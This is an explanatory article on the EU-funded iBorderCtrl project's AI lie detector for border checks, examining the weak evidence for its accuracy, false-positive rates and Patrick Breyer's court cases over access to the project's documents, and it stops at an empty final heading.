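# Patrick Breyer's iBorderCtrl case and the dispute over AI lie detection at EU borders

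## The iBorderCtrl project and the evidence on its lie detector

iBorderCtrl, short for Intelligent Portable Border Control System, was a research project that the European Union funded from 2016 to 2019. Its members developed and tried out tools for screening non-EU travellers at the Union's land borders. Most of the tools dealt with familiar things such as passports, fingerprints and vehicles. One was a lie detector: software that classifies a traveller's answers as truthful or deceptive from video of the face. The usual term for this is automatic deception detection.

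Patrick Breyer, a German civil liberties campaigner and Pirate Party politician, asked the EU for the project's documents in November 2018. He received a few, some with passages blacked out, and in March 2019 he sued for access to the rest. He became a member of the European Parliament that summer. Much of the material he wanted concerned how often the lie detector would flag honest people as liars and whether it would flag some groups more than others.

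The defendant was the European Research Executive Agency (REA), which manages research grants for the European Commission. According to the EU General Court's *Sentenza del Tribunale (Decima Sezione)* (2021), the first judgment in the case, REA signed grant agreement 700626 on 19 April 2016, for 36 months from 1 September of that year. *iBorderCtrl*, a profile of the project by the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, lists the grant as 4,501,877.50 euros, all of it from Horizon 2020, the EU's research funding programme for 2014 to 2020. The money went to a consortium that included Manchester Metropolitan University, Leibniz University Hannover, the Hungarian police, the Polish and Latvian border guards, a Greek security research centre, a Greek railway company and several technology firms. George Boultadakis of the company European Dynamics coordinated the work.

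Hungary, Latvia and Greece hosted the pilots. Warin (2019) reported in *AI Border Guards are Being Tested at the Edge of Fortress Europe* that, for nine months, travellers at the Hungarian-Serbian, Latvian-Russian and Greek-North Macedonian borders could choose to talk to a virtual border guard before crossing.

### The planned border check

The project's official objective, on the EU research portal CORDIS, divides the check into two stages. In the first, the traveller opens an application at home, gives consent, enters personal and travel details and uploads documents such as a passport, a visa and proof of funds. An avatar, a computer-animated border guard, then interviews the traveller by webcam. The Intercept's *We Tested Europe’s New Lie Detector for Travelers* (2019) describes a brown-haired man in a navy blue uniform who asks for the traveller's surname, citizenship and purpose of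 travel. The software analyses the traveller's face during the answers, and the traveller receives a QR code at the end.

At the border a guard scans that code with a handheld device and retrieves the file. The guard takes fingerprints, scans the palm veins and takes a picture of the face to compare with the passport. Travellers with a low risk rating have their papers briefly rechecked, and those with a higher rating are checked more thoroughly. Cars are also searched for people hiding inside, according to *AI-controlled checks to boost security* (2019), a news text from CORDIS. A separate program, the Risk Based Assessment Tool, combines the lie detector's output with the other results and any available data from other sources. These could include police and visa databases and, for travellers who agreed, their Twitter accounts. The guard sees the resulting risk score and decides.

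### From Silent Talker to a deception score

The lie detector came from Manchester Metropolitan University, where researchers had built an earlier system, Silent Talker. Psychologists had long objected to lie detection on the grounds that no single behaviour, such as an averted gaze, reliably indicates lying. The designers accepted this objection, so they fed about 40 small signals at once into an artificial neural network, a program that adjusts its internal weights until its outputs match a set of labelled examples. Training, rather than a psychologist's theory, would determine which combinations of signals went with lying. *Intelligent Deception Detection through Machine Based Interviewing* (O'Shea, Crockett and colleagues, 2018), in which the developers presented the iBorderCtrl version, reports classification rates between 74% and 87% in early experiments.

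That version works on "microgestures", very small movements such as one eye going from fully open to half open. Webcam video arrives at 30 frames per second. One set of neural networks locates the head and the eyes in each frame, and a second set determines their state, for instance whether the left eye is closed. The software then summarises what happened within a one-second window as a list of 38 numbers, most of them about the eyes, the face and the angle of the head. (One of the 38 encodes the person's gender.) It discards any window in which it cannot find the face and both eyes. A final network converts each remaining list into a score *d* between −1, for truthful, and +1, for deceptive. The score for a question is the average over its *n* usable windows:

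*D* = (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₙ) / *n*

An average of −0.05 or lower counts as truthful, +0.05 or higher as deceptive, and anything in between as unknown. The developers set these limits by hand from their own experimental data and intended to adjust them after the first pilot runs. In the finished system, the avatar would have changed its manner between questions depending on the score so far.

Because the network finds its own combinations of behaviour, nobody can state which ones count against a traveller. *iBorderCtrl*, an overview on plaintiff Patrick Breyer's website, reports that the developers say they do not know what the system treats as signs of deception. Confidence in the detector therefore has to rest on tests of its accuracy.

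### The developers' test

O'Shea and colleagues recruited 32 people (30 according to their paper's abstract), of whom 15 told the truth and 17 played liars. Everyone packed a suitcase with ordinary holiday things. The liars also received a false name, a short life story and an invented relative. For them, an accomplice of the experimenters hid a forbidden item in a perfume box. The item was a mock infectious sample in a test tube, soap powder that stood for drugs, or seeds. All participants then answered 13 questions, including "What is in your case?" At this point the avatar was a still picture with a synthetic voice, and a human operator clicked from question to question.

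The recordings yielded 86,586 lists of 38 numbers, about half from each group. The developers measured accuracy in two ways. In the first, material from the same people appeared in both the training and test data, and the best network classified about 96% of the test material correctly. In the second, they trained the network on 30 participants and tested it on the other two, one truthful and one deceptive. They did this nine times with randomly chosen pairs, and average accuracy was 75.55% for truthful people and 73.66% for deceptive ones. Only the second pair of figures is relevant to a border, where the software has no earlier footage of the traveller.

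Even these figures are less reliable than they look, because the results varied widely between runs. In one run the network was right on 100% of the truthful person's material and 10% of the liar's. In another the figures were 38% and 100%. *The politics of deceptive borders* (Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik, 2019), the most detailed outside critique of the system, gives standard deviations of 24 percentage points for the truthful participants and 34 for the deceptive ones. Treating the nine runs as independent gives a 95% interval of about 47% to 100% for average accuracy on liars, which includes the 50% expected by chance, and roughly 57% to 94% for truth-tellers. O'Shea and colleagues set out to test whether detection was statistically better than chance, but they report no significance test for these runs.

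Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik think the network very probably overfitted, meaning that it learned peculiarities of the people in the sample that do not carry over to others. They argue that the 86,586 data points come from only 30 people in each training run, and that one person's data points resemble each other closely. In effect, the network had 30 independent examples from which to learn a rule about 38 variables. Overfitting would explain the steep drop from 96% to about 75%.

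The developers acknowledged that they had too little training data and had not tuned the network, and they expected a larger and more varied sample to improve results on strangers. They also noted that the sample was unbalanced. Of the participants, 22 were white Europeans and 10 had an Asian or Arabic background, and only three of the 15 truth-tellers were women. The nine test runs include only one truthful woman, and her 38% result was the lowest of any truthful participant. One person's result cannot show how the system performs on women in general, and the experiment was far from able to answer questions about differences between groups.

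All this is fairly ordinary for a first prototype, but it is much less than one would want before a trial on real travellers. The "liars" were also volunteers following instructions, with no journey at stake, and a larger sample of the same kind would not fix that. A nervous asylum seeker and a practised smuggler may both behave quite differently from these volunteers.

### Whether faces reveal lies

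Apart from the accuracy figures, Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik question whether lying shows in the face at all. They trace the idea to the psychologist Paul Ekman, who held that lying is emotionally demanding and may leave traces in behaviour. They cite reviews in which people who judged honesty from non-verbal behaviour did little better than chance. One explanation is that liars and truth-tellers both try to seem honest when something depends on the interview. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik also doubt that a camera recording 30 frames per second can capture micro-expressions, which last between 1/25 and 1/5 of a second and which researchers typically record at 200 frames per second.

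The developers could answer part of this criticism, because they distinguish their microgestures from Ekman's micro-expressions and themselves call the research on micro-expressions unpersuasive as a basis for border checks. A network might in principle pick up a pattern that human judges miss. But the pattern must exist and be much the same across cultures, ages and disabilities, or training on one group will not help with the next.

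In a 2024 paper that AlgorithmWatch quotes at length, the psychologists Kristina Suchotzki and Matthias Gamer reviewed the use of AI to detect lies. They found no valid behavioural cue that reliably separates liars from truth-tellers, and no theoretical reason to expect that such a cue or combination of cues exists. They used iBorderCtrl as their example of the field's problems, noting that its samples were small and mostly made up of white Europeans, and that it had apparently not been tested on larger independent samples before the EU paid for trials at real borders.

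Other research has reported better results than iBorderCtrl's. *Deception Detection in Videos* (Wu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) reported an AUC of 0.877 for a fully automatic system tested on people outside its training set. The AUC is the probability that a system gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen truthful statement, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This respectable result counts against the claim that video contains no usable information. But it comes from cross-validation, in which training and test material belong to the same collection of videos, so it cannot show that the system learned something about lying rather than about that collection. Suchotzki and Gamer's verdict also came six years after this result. It seems that software can sometimes separate lies from truths within one set of recordings, but that nobody has identified a signal that would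 let it do so for strangers at a border.

### False positives in a large population

Even if the detector worked as well as its developers' averages suggest, a further arithmetical problem would remain, which the following example illustrates with round numbers.

If 1,000 of 1,000,000 travellers lie and the system is right 75% of the time, for liars and truth-tellers alike, it flags 750 liars and misses 250. It also flags a quarter of the 999,000 honest travellers, producing 249,750 false positives. Of the 250,500 travellers flagged, 750 are lying, or about 0.3%.

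Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik made the same calculation with the developers' exact figures and varied the share of liars. With one liar in 1,000 travellers, they also found that 0.3% of the people flagged would be lying. With one in 20, the proportion rises to 13.69%. A flag would be right half the time only if one traveller in four were lying. The US National Research Council similarly concluded in 2003 that even if the polygraph worked as its vendors claimed, it would produce too many false positives to be useful for screening populations in which few people lie.

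The flag still carries some information that a guard with limited time might find useful. In the illustration, a flagged traveller is three times as likely to be lying as an average one. But that raises the chance from one in 1,000 to only about three in 1,000, and a quarter of all honest travellers would face a closer look.

In the only published trial by an outsider, a reporter for The Intercept took the test in 2019 before crossing the Serbian-Hungarian border and answered every question honestly. The system classed four of her 16 answers as false and gave her a score of 48 out of 100. The Hungarian officer told her that this result suggested further checks, but did not carry them out. She saw the result only after filing a request under data protection law. Breyer later described the four wrong answers as an error rate of 25%. One person's interview cannot establish an error rate, but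 if the developers' average accuracy for truthful people holds for individual answers, an honest traveller should expect about four false alarms in 16 questions, the same number the reporter had.

### The case for the project

The consortium argued mainly that the system would make border checks faster. Officials wanted quicker ways to check the more than 700 million people who enter the EU each year, and registration at home would move slow checks away from the queue. An avatar could interview everyone without taking up a guard's time. O'Shea and colleagues added that human interviewers get tired and reach differing opinions about the same behaviour. The project's final report, CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, says the system would especially benefit "bona fide" travellers. This is plausible for document checks and face matching, but the lie detector's benefit depends on how many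 honest people it sends to the slow queue, and that number could be very large at the accuracy the developers measured. The risk tool also weighed other evidence, so a deceptive rating may not always have led to a longer check.

Defenders also stressed that a human makes the final decision. That safeguard worked when the Hungarian officer let the reporter pass. It works less well for a traveller who meets a more cautious officer, because the traveller does not normally learn the score and the officer cannot find out what produced it.

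Participation in the pilots was voluntary, and the project's website stated that problems of discrimination or human dignity "therefore cannot occur". Consent makes it acceptable to try out an unproven tool on adults who know what they are agreeing to, but it does not make the tool equally accurate for all of them. The plan was also for a system that might one day be used for travellers in general, not only volunteers.

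The most important defence of iBorderCtrl was that it was research. REA told the court that the project tested new technologies in controlled scenarios and did not aim to build a working system for real users. The scientists wanted to know whether non-verbal signs of deception exist, and their experiments would "support or refute" that hypothesis, according to a project statement quoted by The Next Web (2018). A Commission spokesman told Bacchi (2021), in *High-tech lie detector used at Europe borders face scrutiny*, that nobody had expected ready-made products, and the project itself acknowledged risks to fundamental rights that would need more research "before a concept goes live". This defence has considerable merit, because public research ought to be free to examine doubtful ideas and a negative result would have been worth having.

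Two things weaken the defence. First, in a report to REA that AlgorithmWatch obtained, the consortium said the objective was to "one day move beyond research outcomes and onto real products on the market". Second, an experiment meant to support or refute a hypothesis is only useful if someone measures and publishes the error rate.

According to Breyer, the Commission also said in 2019 that independent experts had assessed the proposal and that a technical review had confirmed its scientific assumptions, including the "statistical significance" of the lie detector. The assessment remained secret. Patrick Breyer's *False incrimination and discrimination* quotes REA as telling the court that it had "not examined whether the subject and methods of the project are scientifically ...". Taken at face value, the two statements are hard to reconcile, but they may refer to different stages of review,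 and both are reported by Breyer, the plaintiff.

### The Commission's answers on error rates

As a member of Parliament, Breyer asked the Commission in writing how often the system produced false positives and whether it was biased against particular groups. Ylva Johansson, the commissioner for home affairs, answered in March 2020. Her reply, the European Commission's *Parliamentary question* (2020), contains no error rate and does not mention differences between groups. Seven months after the project had ended, she wrote that detailed results were "not available yet" and that public research reports would follow later in 2020. She added that any operational use would first require careful assessment.

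Johansson also wrote that, according to the project, the trials had involved only its own staff. This does not fit the other accounts. The Intercept's reporter took the test and a Hungarian officer read her score from his device, and Warin described the test being offered to ordinary travellers at three borders. Pilots involving only staff could not have shown how the detector performs on the travelling public, but if travellers did take part, the Commission had wrong information about a project it was paying for.

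Breyer asked a second time, and he summarises the outcome of the two questions on his website as an admission that the project had not evaluated what proportion of people the software classed as liars, how often it was wrong, or whether it was wrong more often for some groups. This is his wording, not the Commission's, but nothing in the official record contradicts it. The final report on CORDIS mentions "very interesting and promising results" from the pilots but gives no figures. More than five years after the project ended, AlgorithmWatch still had no access to the reports on the pilots.

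## The 2021 General Court judgment on the project's documents

Breyer based his lawsuit on Regulation 1049/2001, which gives the public a right of access to documents held by EU institutions. Applicants do not have to say why they want a document, but an institution must give reasons if it refuses. The case went to the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts.

### From the request to the judgment

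On 5 November 2018 Breyer asked the European Commission for the documents on the approval of iBorderCtrl and those that the consortium had written since. The latter were deliverables, the numbered reports that the consortium had to submit to REA. The Commission passed the request on to REA. On 23 November REA pointed him to one deliverable that was already public, released part of another and refused the rest. Three days later he asked for a second review, as the regulation allows, and agreed that REA could black out people's names.

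REA's final decision, of 17 January 2019, left 14 deliverables in dispute. It released parts of three and withheld the other 11 completely. Breyer sued on 15 March 2019. In November 2020 the Court ordered REA to give the judges the full texts, which Breyer could not see. The hearing took place on 5 February 2021. Statewatch's *EU secrecy of border control lie detector research project examined in court* (2021) reproduces a press release issued that day by Breyer's office, headlined "Judges question non-disclosure". The Court gave its judgment on 15 December 2021.

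A side dispute concerned who had taken the lie detector test. REA told the Court that only border guards and project staff had taken part in the pilots, much as Commissioner Johansson had told Parliament. Breyer submitted extracts from websites to rebut this, and the Court admitted them over REA's objection but did not decide who was right.

### The legal test

Under Article 4(2) of the regulation, an institution must refuse access where disclosure would undermine someone's commercial interests, unless an overriding public interest requires disclosure. The EU General Court applied this rule in four steps:

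1. Does the document fall under an exception?
2. Would disclosure do concrete and actual harm to the interest that the exception protects? The risk has to be real, not hypothetical.
3. Does this apply to the whole document, or can the institution black out some passages and release the others?
4. Does an overriding public interest require release of the protected material anyway?

Courts read the exceptions narrowly. The institution has to justify its refusal on the first three points, while the applicant has the burden of proof on the fourth. The Court's examples of commercial interests are business strategies, commercial relationships, working methods and data that reveal a firm's expertise, but not everything about a company counts as a commercial interest.

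REA argued for stronger protection than this. The Horizon 2020 rules provide for the confidentiality of material that participants submit as confidential, and the grant agreement extended this protection for four years after the 36-month project, until the end of August 2023. The agreement also marked nearly all the disputed deliverables as confidential. REA said it had therefore presumed that releasing them would do harm. It argued that without such protection, researchers might stop applying for EU money.

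Breyer replied that the agreement itself lifts confidentiality where EU law requires disclosure, so the access regulation should prevail. The Court accepted neither position and held that REA had to apply both sets of rules together. A "confidential" label indicates that a document's content may be sensitive, but it cannot justify a refusal by itself. REA still has to examine each document. The judges also thought that the worry about deterring researchers was unfounded, since that examination takes researchers' legitimate interests into account. If REA had won this point, a consortium could have kept its files from the public for years by agreeing at the start to label them confidential.

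### The harms that REA claimed

REA said in its decision that disclosure could cause four harms. Competitors could anticipate the consortium members' strategies and weak points, for example when bidding for public contracts. They could also copy know-how and methods, improve their own products and gain an unfair advantage in applying for patents or approvals. The members might find it harder to attract investors, because the information was valuable only while secret. Disclosure could also damage the reputation of the members and of people connected with them.

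The Court largely accepted the argument about competitors where the information was the consortium's own. Participants in Horizon 2020 projects own their results and may exploit them commercially. Breyer objected that many members were universities and research bodies and so had no commercial interests as such, but the judges disagreed. His own account of the technology supports the judges on this point. According to his *Transparency lawsuit against secret EU surveillance research*, the scientists at Manchester Metropolitan University had patented the lie detector and were selling it through Silent Talker Ltd.

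The Court rejected this argument for general information, because a rival gains no unfair advantage from a summary of data protection law that it could compile from public sources. The Court did not separately address the point about investors.

The Court found that REA had not explained how disclosing the general parts of the ethics and legal reports could harm anyone's reputation. It added that the project's purpose was public knowledge, and that anyone could infer from it that such a system raises ethical and legal concerns. The existence of those concerns was therefore neither a trade secret nor commercially sensitive. This helps later applicants, because an agency cannot withhold a whole ethics report merely because it shows that a project was ethically doubtful. It may still be able to withhold the details of those doubts, as the outcome for the ethics reports shows.

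### The result for each document

| Documents | REA's decision | The Court's ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Documents on the project's approval | No decision | REA had to decide on them |
| D 1.3, appointment of the ethics adviser | Full refusal | Refusal unfounded |
| D 1.1, ethics adviser's first report; D 1.2, ethics of profiling; D 2.3, legal and ethical review | Full refusal | Partial access due |
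| D 2.1, analysis of requirements; D 2.2, system architecture | Full refusal | Partial access due |
| D 3.1, data collection devices | Partial access | Wider access due |
| D 7.3 and D 7.8, communication plans | Partial access | Wider access due |
| D 8.1, quality management plan | Full refusal | Refusal upheld |
| D 8.3, D 8.4, D 8.5 and D 8.7, progress and annual reports | Full refusal | Refusal upheld |

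The Court annulled parts of REA's decision, but the annulment did not itself give Breyer access to the documents on which he had won. REA still had to choose which passages to release in line with the judgment.

REA had never ruled on the approval documents. It said Breyer should have mentioned them again when he asked for the second review. The Court answered that he had referred back to his original request and had not withdrawn any of it. The documents were potentially important because the funding decision had depended on the secret expert assessment of the proposal.

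D 1.3 was an easier case. REA had refused to release it, saying it contained ethical and legal assessments of the project's technology. The judges read it and found a CV and the adviser's letter accepting the job. REA then argued that disclosure would harm the adviser's independence and business interests, but it had not given that reason in its decision. The adviser was also independent of the consortium, whose interests were the only ones REA had invoked.

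In the technical documents, the Court distinguished the consortium's own work from descriptions of existing practices and technology. D 2.1 surveys existing technology and describes how the participating states check their borders, which the judges considered a public matter. The blacked-out parts of D 3.1 include descriptions of devices that anyone could buy. REA could withhold which of these devices the consortium chose and how it planned to combine them, but not the descriptions themselves.

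The Court let the progress reports stay secret in full because they described tasks, methods and tools in detail, all of which it classed as know-how. REA had argued that competitors could save time and money by learning from the reports which steps had proved irrelevant or superfluous. A company has good reason to guard such knowledge, but helping others avoid dead ends is one of the main benefits that publishing publicly funded research can bring.

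Even if Breyer had won completely, he would probably not have obtained the pilots' error rates, because the latest progress report in the case covered the project only up to month 24 (August 2018), and the consortium had planned the pilots for the third year.

Breyer called the judgment an "important partial success" and said that trade secrets would no longer be a "killer argument" against access. *European court supports transparency in risky EU border tech experiments*, published by EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, quotes the migration lawyer Petra Molnar calling for "stricter governance mechanisms". The headline somewhat overstates the ruling, since the Court allowed REA to keep much about this experiment secret.

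### The ethics reports

The Court's distinction is clearest in the three reports on ethics and law. D 1.1 sets out how the developers should deal with ethical and legal concerns in each component, during the research and in any later use. D 1.2 covers profiling and the risk of stigmatising individuals and groups, and analyses false positives and false negatives. D 2.3, written by one of the universities, explains how EU and national law apply to the different tools.

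REA regarded all of this as specific to iBorderCtrl. Breyer replied that a technology's ethical risks are not in themselves a business secret. He also cited a recommendation by the Council of Europe's human rights commissioner that human rights assessments of AI should be published before the AI is used. REA answered that the recommendation was not binding and did not apply to a project that a public body merely funded.

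The EU General Court read the reports and divided their contents in two. One part of each report covers EU border policy, the relevant law and general questions about automated deception detection and automated risk assessment that would arise for any such system. REA claimed that compiling this material was intellectual work that deserved protection. The judges accepted that a compilation of public information can have commercial value, but only if it adds something, such as new scientific conclusions or an innovative strategy that gives a firm an advantage. REA had not shown that this material added anything of the kind, so it could not withhold it.

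The assessment of iBorderCtrl itself remained protected because, the Court reasoned, it referred to the consortium's know-how, methods and strategies, or contained information from which a reader could identify them. Readers of the released parts could therefore learn what the law requires of a lie detector at a border, but not whether the consortium thought its own detector met those requirements.

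This result is hard to defend from the public's point of view, since the passages on false positives and stigmatisation were among those that mattered most to travellers. It is easier to defend as an application of the exception, because the judges had the full texts before them and an explanation of why a tool makes mistakes may well reveal how it works. D 1.2 also dates from the project's eighth month, long before the pilots, so it cannot have contained their results. Still, competitors would learn much less from a finding that a system could stigmatise a group than from a description of its architecture, and the judges did not explain in any detail why REA could not separate the two.

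### The communication plan

REA had given Breyer a redacted copy of iBorderCtrl's *D7.3 Dissemination and communication plan* (2017). Before the Court ruled on access to it, he found a technical way to remove the redactions, sent the unredacted document to the Court on 23 March 2021 and published it on his website. The Court reopened the proceedings to admit the full text.

Some of the hidden passages matched REA's description and concerned the members' relations with particular commercial and academic partners, but others dealt with politics. The consortium wrote that "a statutory legal basis will be required" for some of its tools, and that the law would have to change for functions including the lie detector and the risk assessment. "To foster such legal reforms", it planned to reach members of the European and national parliaments, the Commission's home affairs department, ministries,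 police forces and border guards.

In the plan, the consortium was less hopeful about citizens. It thought that some might object to the technology on ethical grounds and that "a robust majority" was unlikely to support its use. A controversial debate might also "hamper" the policies that iBorderCtrl needed.

Breyer accused the consortium of using research money to lobby for restrictions on fundamental rights. His press release, *Big brother "video lie detector"*, quotes the passages above but leaves out a qualification from the same section. The consortium advised against asking policymakers to change the law at that stage, because the technology and the legal assessment could still change. It planned to give them basic information for the time being and write a policy paper near the end of the project. The text is evidence that the consortium intended to seek legal reform, but not that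 it had already lobbied for it.

The consortium's plans are hard to reconcile with REA's description of iBorderCtrl as a test of technologies with no working system in view. Researchers often tell lawmakers about their findings, and they can properly say that a tool would need a legal basis. But this consortium was planning for the law to change before it knew whether its lie detector worked, and it saw public debate partly as an obstacle.

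The plan also lists deliverables that the consortium then intended to make public, including D 3.1. Breyer says the consortium withdrew such documents after public criticism. The judgment supports part of this account. The grant agreement had classed D 3.1 as a document to be checked for sensitivity before release, and its status was being changed to "confidential" when Breyer made his request. The Court gave no reason for the change.

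The judges criticised Breyer for bypassing the legal procedure for access and not waiting to learn whether he was entitled to the redacted text. They still ruled on D 7.3 because REA had neither released the full document nor withdrawn its refusal, so he still had an interest in a decision. His removal of the redactions did not affect whether the refusal had been lawful.

Breyer won in part on the substance, for both D 7.3 and its later version, D 7.8. REA could withhold the strategy for approaching possible business partners, but not the plans for promoting the project to everyone else, because it had not explained why these were more sensitive than similar passages it had already released. Because of his conduct, Breyer had to pay the costs of submitting the text and of REA's written reply. REA paid the rest of its own costs and half of his.

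### The public interest in disclosure

Breyer finally argued that the public interest in disclosing the material that remained protected outweighed the consortium's interest. He said that the public should have access to research it pays for, and that scientists need to be able to test and reproduce results, especially where they dispute that a method works at all. He also said that the project was questionable on ethical and human rights grounds and that the media had reported on it widely. He added that parliaments and voters needed the facts before deciding whether to permit such technology, and that public money should not go into tools that the law forbids or that society might reject.

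Breyer also argued that the commercial interests carried little weight because much about the system was already known, it seemed mainly to combine existing technology, and patents and copyright would protect the inventions after disclosure.

The EU General Court found none of the six interests overriding, alone or together. An applicant cannot rely on general appeals to transparency and has to show why transparency is especially pressing in the particular case. On the interest of the public, scientists and the media in the results, the Court pointed to the Horizon 2020 rules, which oblige participants to disseminate their results, provide open access to peer-reviewed publications and submit summaries that REA can publish. EU institutions and member states have further rights of access. The Court found that Breyer had not shown this system to be inadequate.

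On ethics, the Court noted that the funding rules already require respect for fundamental rights and that an independent adviser had reviewed the project. Breyer did not claim that the pilots had violated anyone's rights. His concern was about possible future use, and the Court thought the published results would address it. The Court also gave transparency less weight because REA's work was administrative rather than legislative.

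The judges agreed with Breyer that the public has an interest in an informed, democratic debate about whether such technology is desirable and should be publicly funded. But they held that, because iBorderCtrl was only a research project, this debate could be based on the results published under the Horizon 2020 rules.

This reasoning depends on what consortia publish. The General Court of the European Union's *Sitzungsbericht* (2020), a judge's summary of both sides' arguments for the hearing, records REA's position that open access covers only peer-reviewed publications and that the wider duty to disseminate results is subject to the confidentiality provisions. On that reading, a consortium that never submits its error rates to a journal need not give the public access to them, and can also invoke confidentiality for the underlying reports. The rules that were supposed to make disclosure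 unnecessary therefore allowed much the same secrecy as the refusal Breyer was challenging.

Little was published about the lie detector, mainly a small experiment that its developers ran before the pilots and a final report that gave no figures for the pilots. According to Patrick Breyer, the only scientific assessments of the technology came from Manchester Metropolitan University, which had a commercial stake in it. This was enough for people to debate whether they wanted lie detectors at borders, but not to establish how often the pilots had wrongly flagged travellers as lying, or whether this had happened more often to some groups.

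In the Court's defence, REA had made its decision in January 2019, when the project was still running and final results could not yet exist. Breyer also bore the burden of proof. He had told the Court that the published information was obviously insufficient to check the pilots but, as far as the judgment shows, had not demonstrated this in detail. However, the judges were writing more than two years after the project had ended, and they relied on its published results without discussing what any of them contained.

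## The 2023 appeal judgment and what was released

Breyer appealed to the Court of Justice, the higher of the EU's two courts, on 25 February 2022. He asked it to set aside the 2021 judgment and annul REA's decision in full, according to the notice in the Official Journal of the European Union (2022). The Court rules only on points of law in such appeals, so it would not hear new evidence about the lie detector or what the project had published.

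Breyer now accepted that the exception for commercial interests covered the passages still withheld, and disputed only the finding that no public interest overrode that exception. His press release, *Breyer appeals court ruling on secretive EU AI "video lie detector" research*, says that the secrecy disrespected the role of science and the media as independent watchdogs. Three judges dismissed the appeal on 7 September 2023, according to Biometric Update's *EU court rules research can be trade secret*, but they found two errors in the General Court's reasoning.

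### The arguments on appeal

Breyer relied on four public interests, which De Bandt's *Breyer Case*, a law firm's summary of the judgment, lists with the Court's answers. One was that the EU had paid for the whole project. The Court accepted that an EU-funded project to develop a new technology can create a genuine public interest in its documents, but considered this too general a reason to show that the interest must prevail. *EU: Court denies full transparency about emotion recognition*, a statement by ARTICLE 19, a free-expression organisation that supported the appeal, reports that "general considerations" did not make the need for transparency "particularly pressing".

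The Court could hardly have decided this point differently. If public funding alone were enough to require disclosure, the exception would protect almost nothing that a company produced with an EU grant, and Horizon 2020's confidentiality rules would have little purpose.

Breyer's argument about the scientific, media and democratic interest in the project was stronger. The General Court had acknowledged that interest but held that the Horizon 2020 rules on publishing results satisfied it. Breyer replied that the interest arises when research begins and must be met before it ends, and that summaries of results are not enough for scientists, journalists or the public. By his account, REA's lawyer had told the General Court that "Democratic control of research funding is not necessary", because the project was not yet about using the technology.

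The Court of Justice upheld the General Court's main conclusion, though it did not go as far as REA's lawyer. According to ARTICLE 19, the court held that because iBorderCtrl was a research project, the public needed access only to its results, not to the research process.

Making the public wait for results has some merit. Early files may describe ideas that the researchers later drop, and a consortium that expects every draft to reach the newspapers may write less candidly about its doubts. But by the time results appear, the money has been spent. In this case the consortium had also planned to brief policymakers during the research, so the people who could change the law would have heard about the technology well before most of those whom the change would affect.

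Breyer also argued that the public had an interest in examining the tools' scientific basis and reliability. According to his overview of the case, REA had told the court that a project's methods need not be recognised in science to receive EU funding. That rule is sensible because research often starts from unproven methods, but it makes later outside checks more important. De Bandt records no separate answer to Breyer's argument. The judges seem to have treated it as part of the scientific interest, which the published results were supposed to satisfy.

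Breyer's last argument was that the technologies were likely to affect fundamental rights. The General Court had answered, among other things, that the funding rules already required participants to respect those rights. The Court of Justice rejected this answer, but that did not help his case.

### The two errors and why the appeal still failed

The error about fundamental rights was to presume that the participants had respected them because they were obliged to. The Court of Justice held that the obligation creates no such presumption and does not rule out an overriding public interest in disclosure. An agency therefore cannot rely on the obligation to refuse documents that someone wants in order to check whether the participants, or the EU institutions themselves, complied.

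The General Court's other error was to count it in favour of secrecy that EU institutions and member states can ask for information about a funded project's results. The Court of Justice pointed out that this right covers only information relevant to public policy and that the recipients must keep it confidential. A ministry that had obtained the lie detector's error rate this way could have used the figure in drafting policy but could not have told travellers what it was. Regulation 1049/2001 has a different purpose and gives access to the public.

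Neither error changed the outcome, because the Court considered both faulty passages to have been included only "for the sake of completeness". Judges often give a second reason when the first already decides a point. If the second reason is wrong, the first still supports the result, so an appeal against the second alone fails.

The General Court's reliance on published results decided the outcome. It had considered those results sufficient to serve the scientific, media and democratic interests and to allow a debate about fundamental rights. The argument based on public funding failed separately because it was too general.

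The refusal therefore depended more heavily after the appeal on the assumption that the consortium would publish enough. Nothing in De Bandt's account suggests that the judges compared this assumption with what the consortium had actually published, which included no error rates from the pilots. They had limited room to do so in an appeal on points of law. As a result, the weakest part of the 2021 judgment survived, although the Court corrected two less important passages.

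The corrections may still help other applicants. De Bandt describes the EU courts as reluctant to find an overriding public interest and calls this judgment a "first step" towards doing so. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2024)266* (2024), its annual report on access to documents, lists the case among those that clarified the concept. The effect will depend largely on officials, because few disputes reach a judge. In 2023 the Commission received 7,274 initial requests and 599 requests for a second review, and applicants and others brought 19 new court cases involving it.

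### The released files

REA released documents to Breyer because of the 2021 judgment, not the Court of Justice's later ruling. His press release on the appeal judgment, *Breyer's lawsuit forces EU to publish secret AI surveillance research*, describes a large number of documents, some complete and others partly blacked out. He published them on his website the same day. REA released only the general parts of the ethics and legal reports. The following summary of Breyer's overview shows what stayed secret about iBorderCtrl itself.

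| Documents | Material still withheld |
|---|---|
| D 1.1 and D 1.2, ethics reports | Concerns about dignity, privacy, discrimination and stigmatisation; false positives and false negatives; safeguards for the research and for later operation |
| D 2.3, legal and ethical review | EU and national legal requirements as they apply to iBorderCtrl's tools |
| D 2.1 and D 2.2, technical reports | Technical requirements and details of seven components, including the lie detector, face matching and the detection of hidden people |
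| D 3.1, data collection devices | The process for collecting personal data |
| D 8.1, quality management plan | Assessment of the quality of results; risk management |
| D 8.3, D 8.4, D 8.5 and D 8.7, progress and annual reports | Progress, including foreseen and unforeseen risks and the consortium's responses |

Some of these redactions are easy to understand, since a competitor would want to copy the design of the seven components. The case for withholding the safeguards against discrimination is much weaker, especially those for later operation, because they concern how an authority ought to treat travellers. The progress reports might also have shown which problems the consortium had failed to foresee in the first two years. The general chapters of an early ethics report could not show this.

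The 2021 judgment had also required REA to decide on the documents about the project's approval. According to Breyer's overview, the EU refuses to publish either the scientific evaluation of the proposal or the external ethics evaluation that the Commission cites to defend the project.

Breyer says the files he received prove that everyone involved knew using the lie detector would be "illegal and unethical", and that the participants ignored this for the sake of profit. He quotes no passage in his press release to support this. The communication plan does show that the consortium knew some of its tools would need a new legal basis, so using them under existing law could well have been illegal. The released files can offer less support for the claim that the participants knew it was unethical, because knowing that a tool needs legislation is different from believing it to be unethical, and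 REA withheld the consortium's ethical assessment of its own system.

### Whether Breyer won or lost

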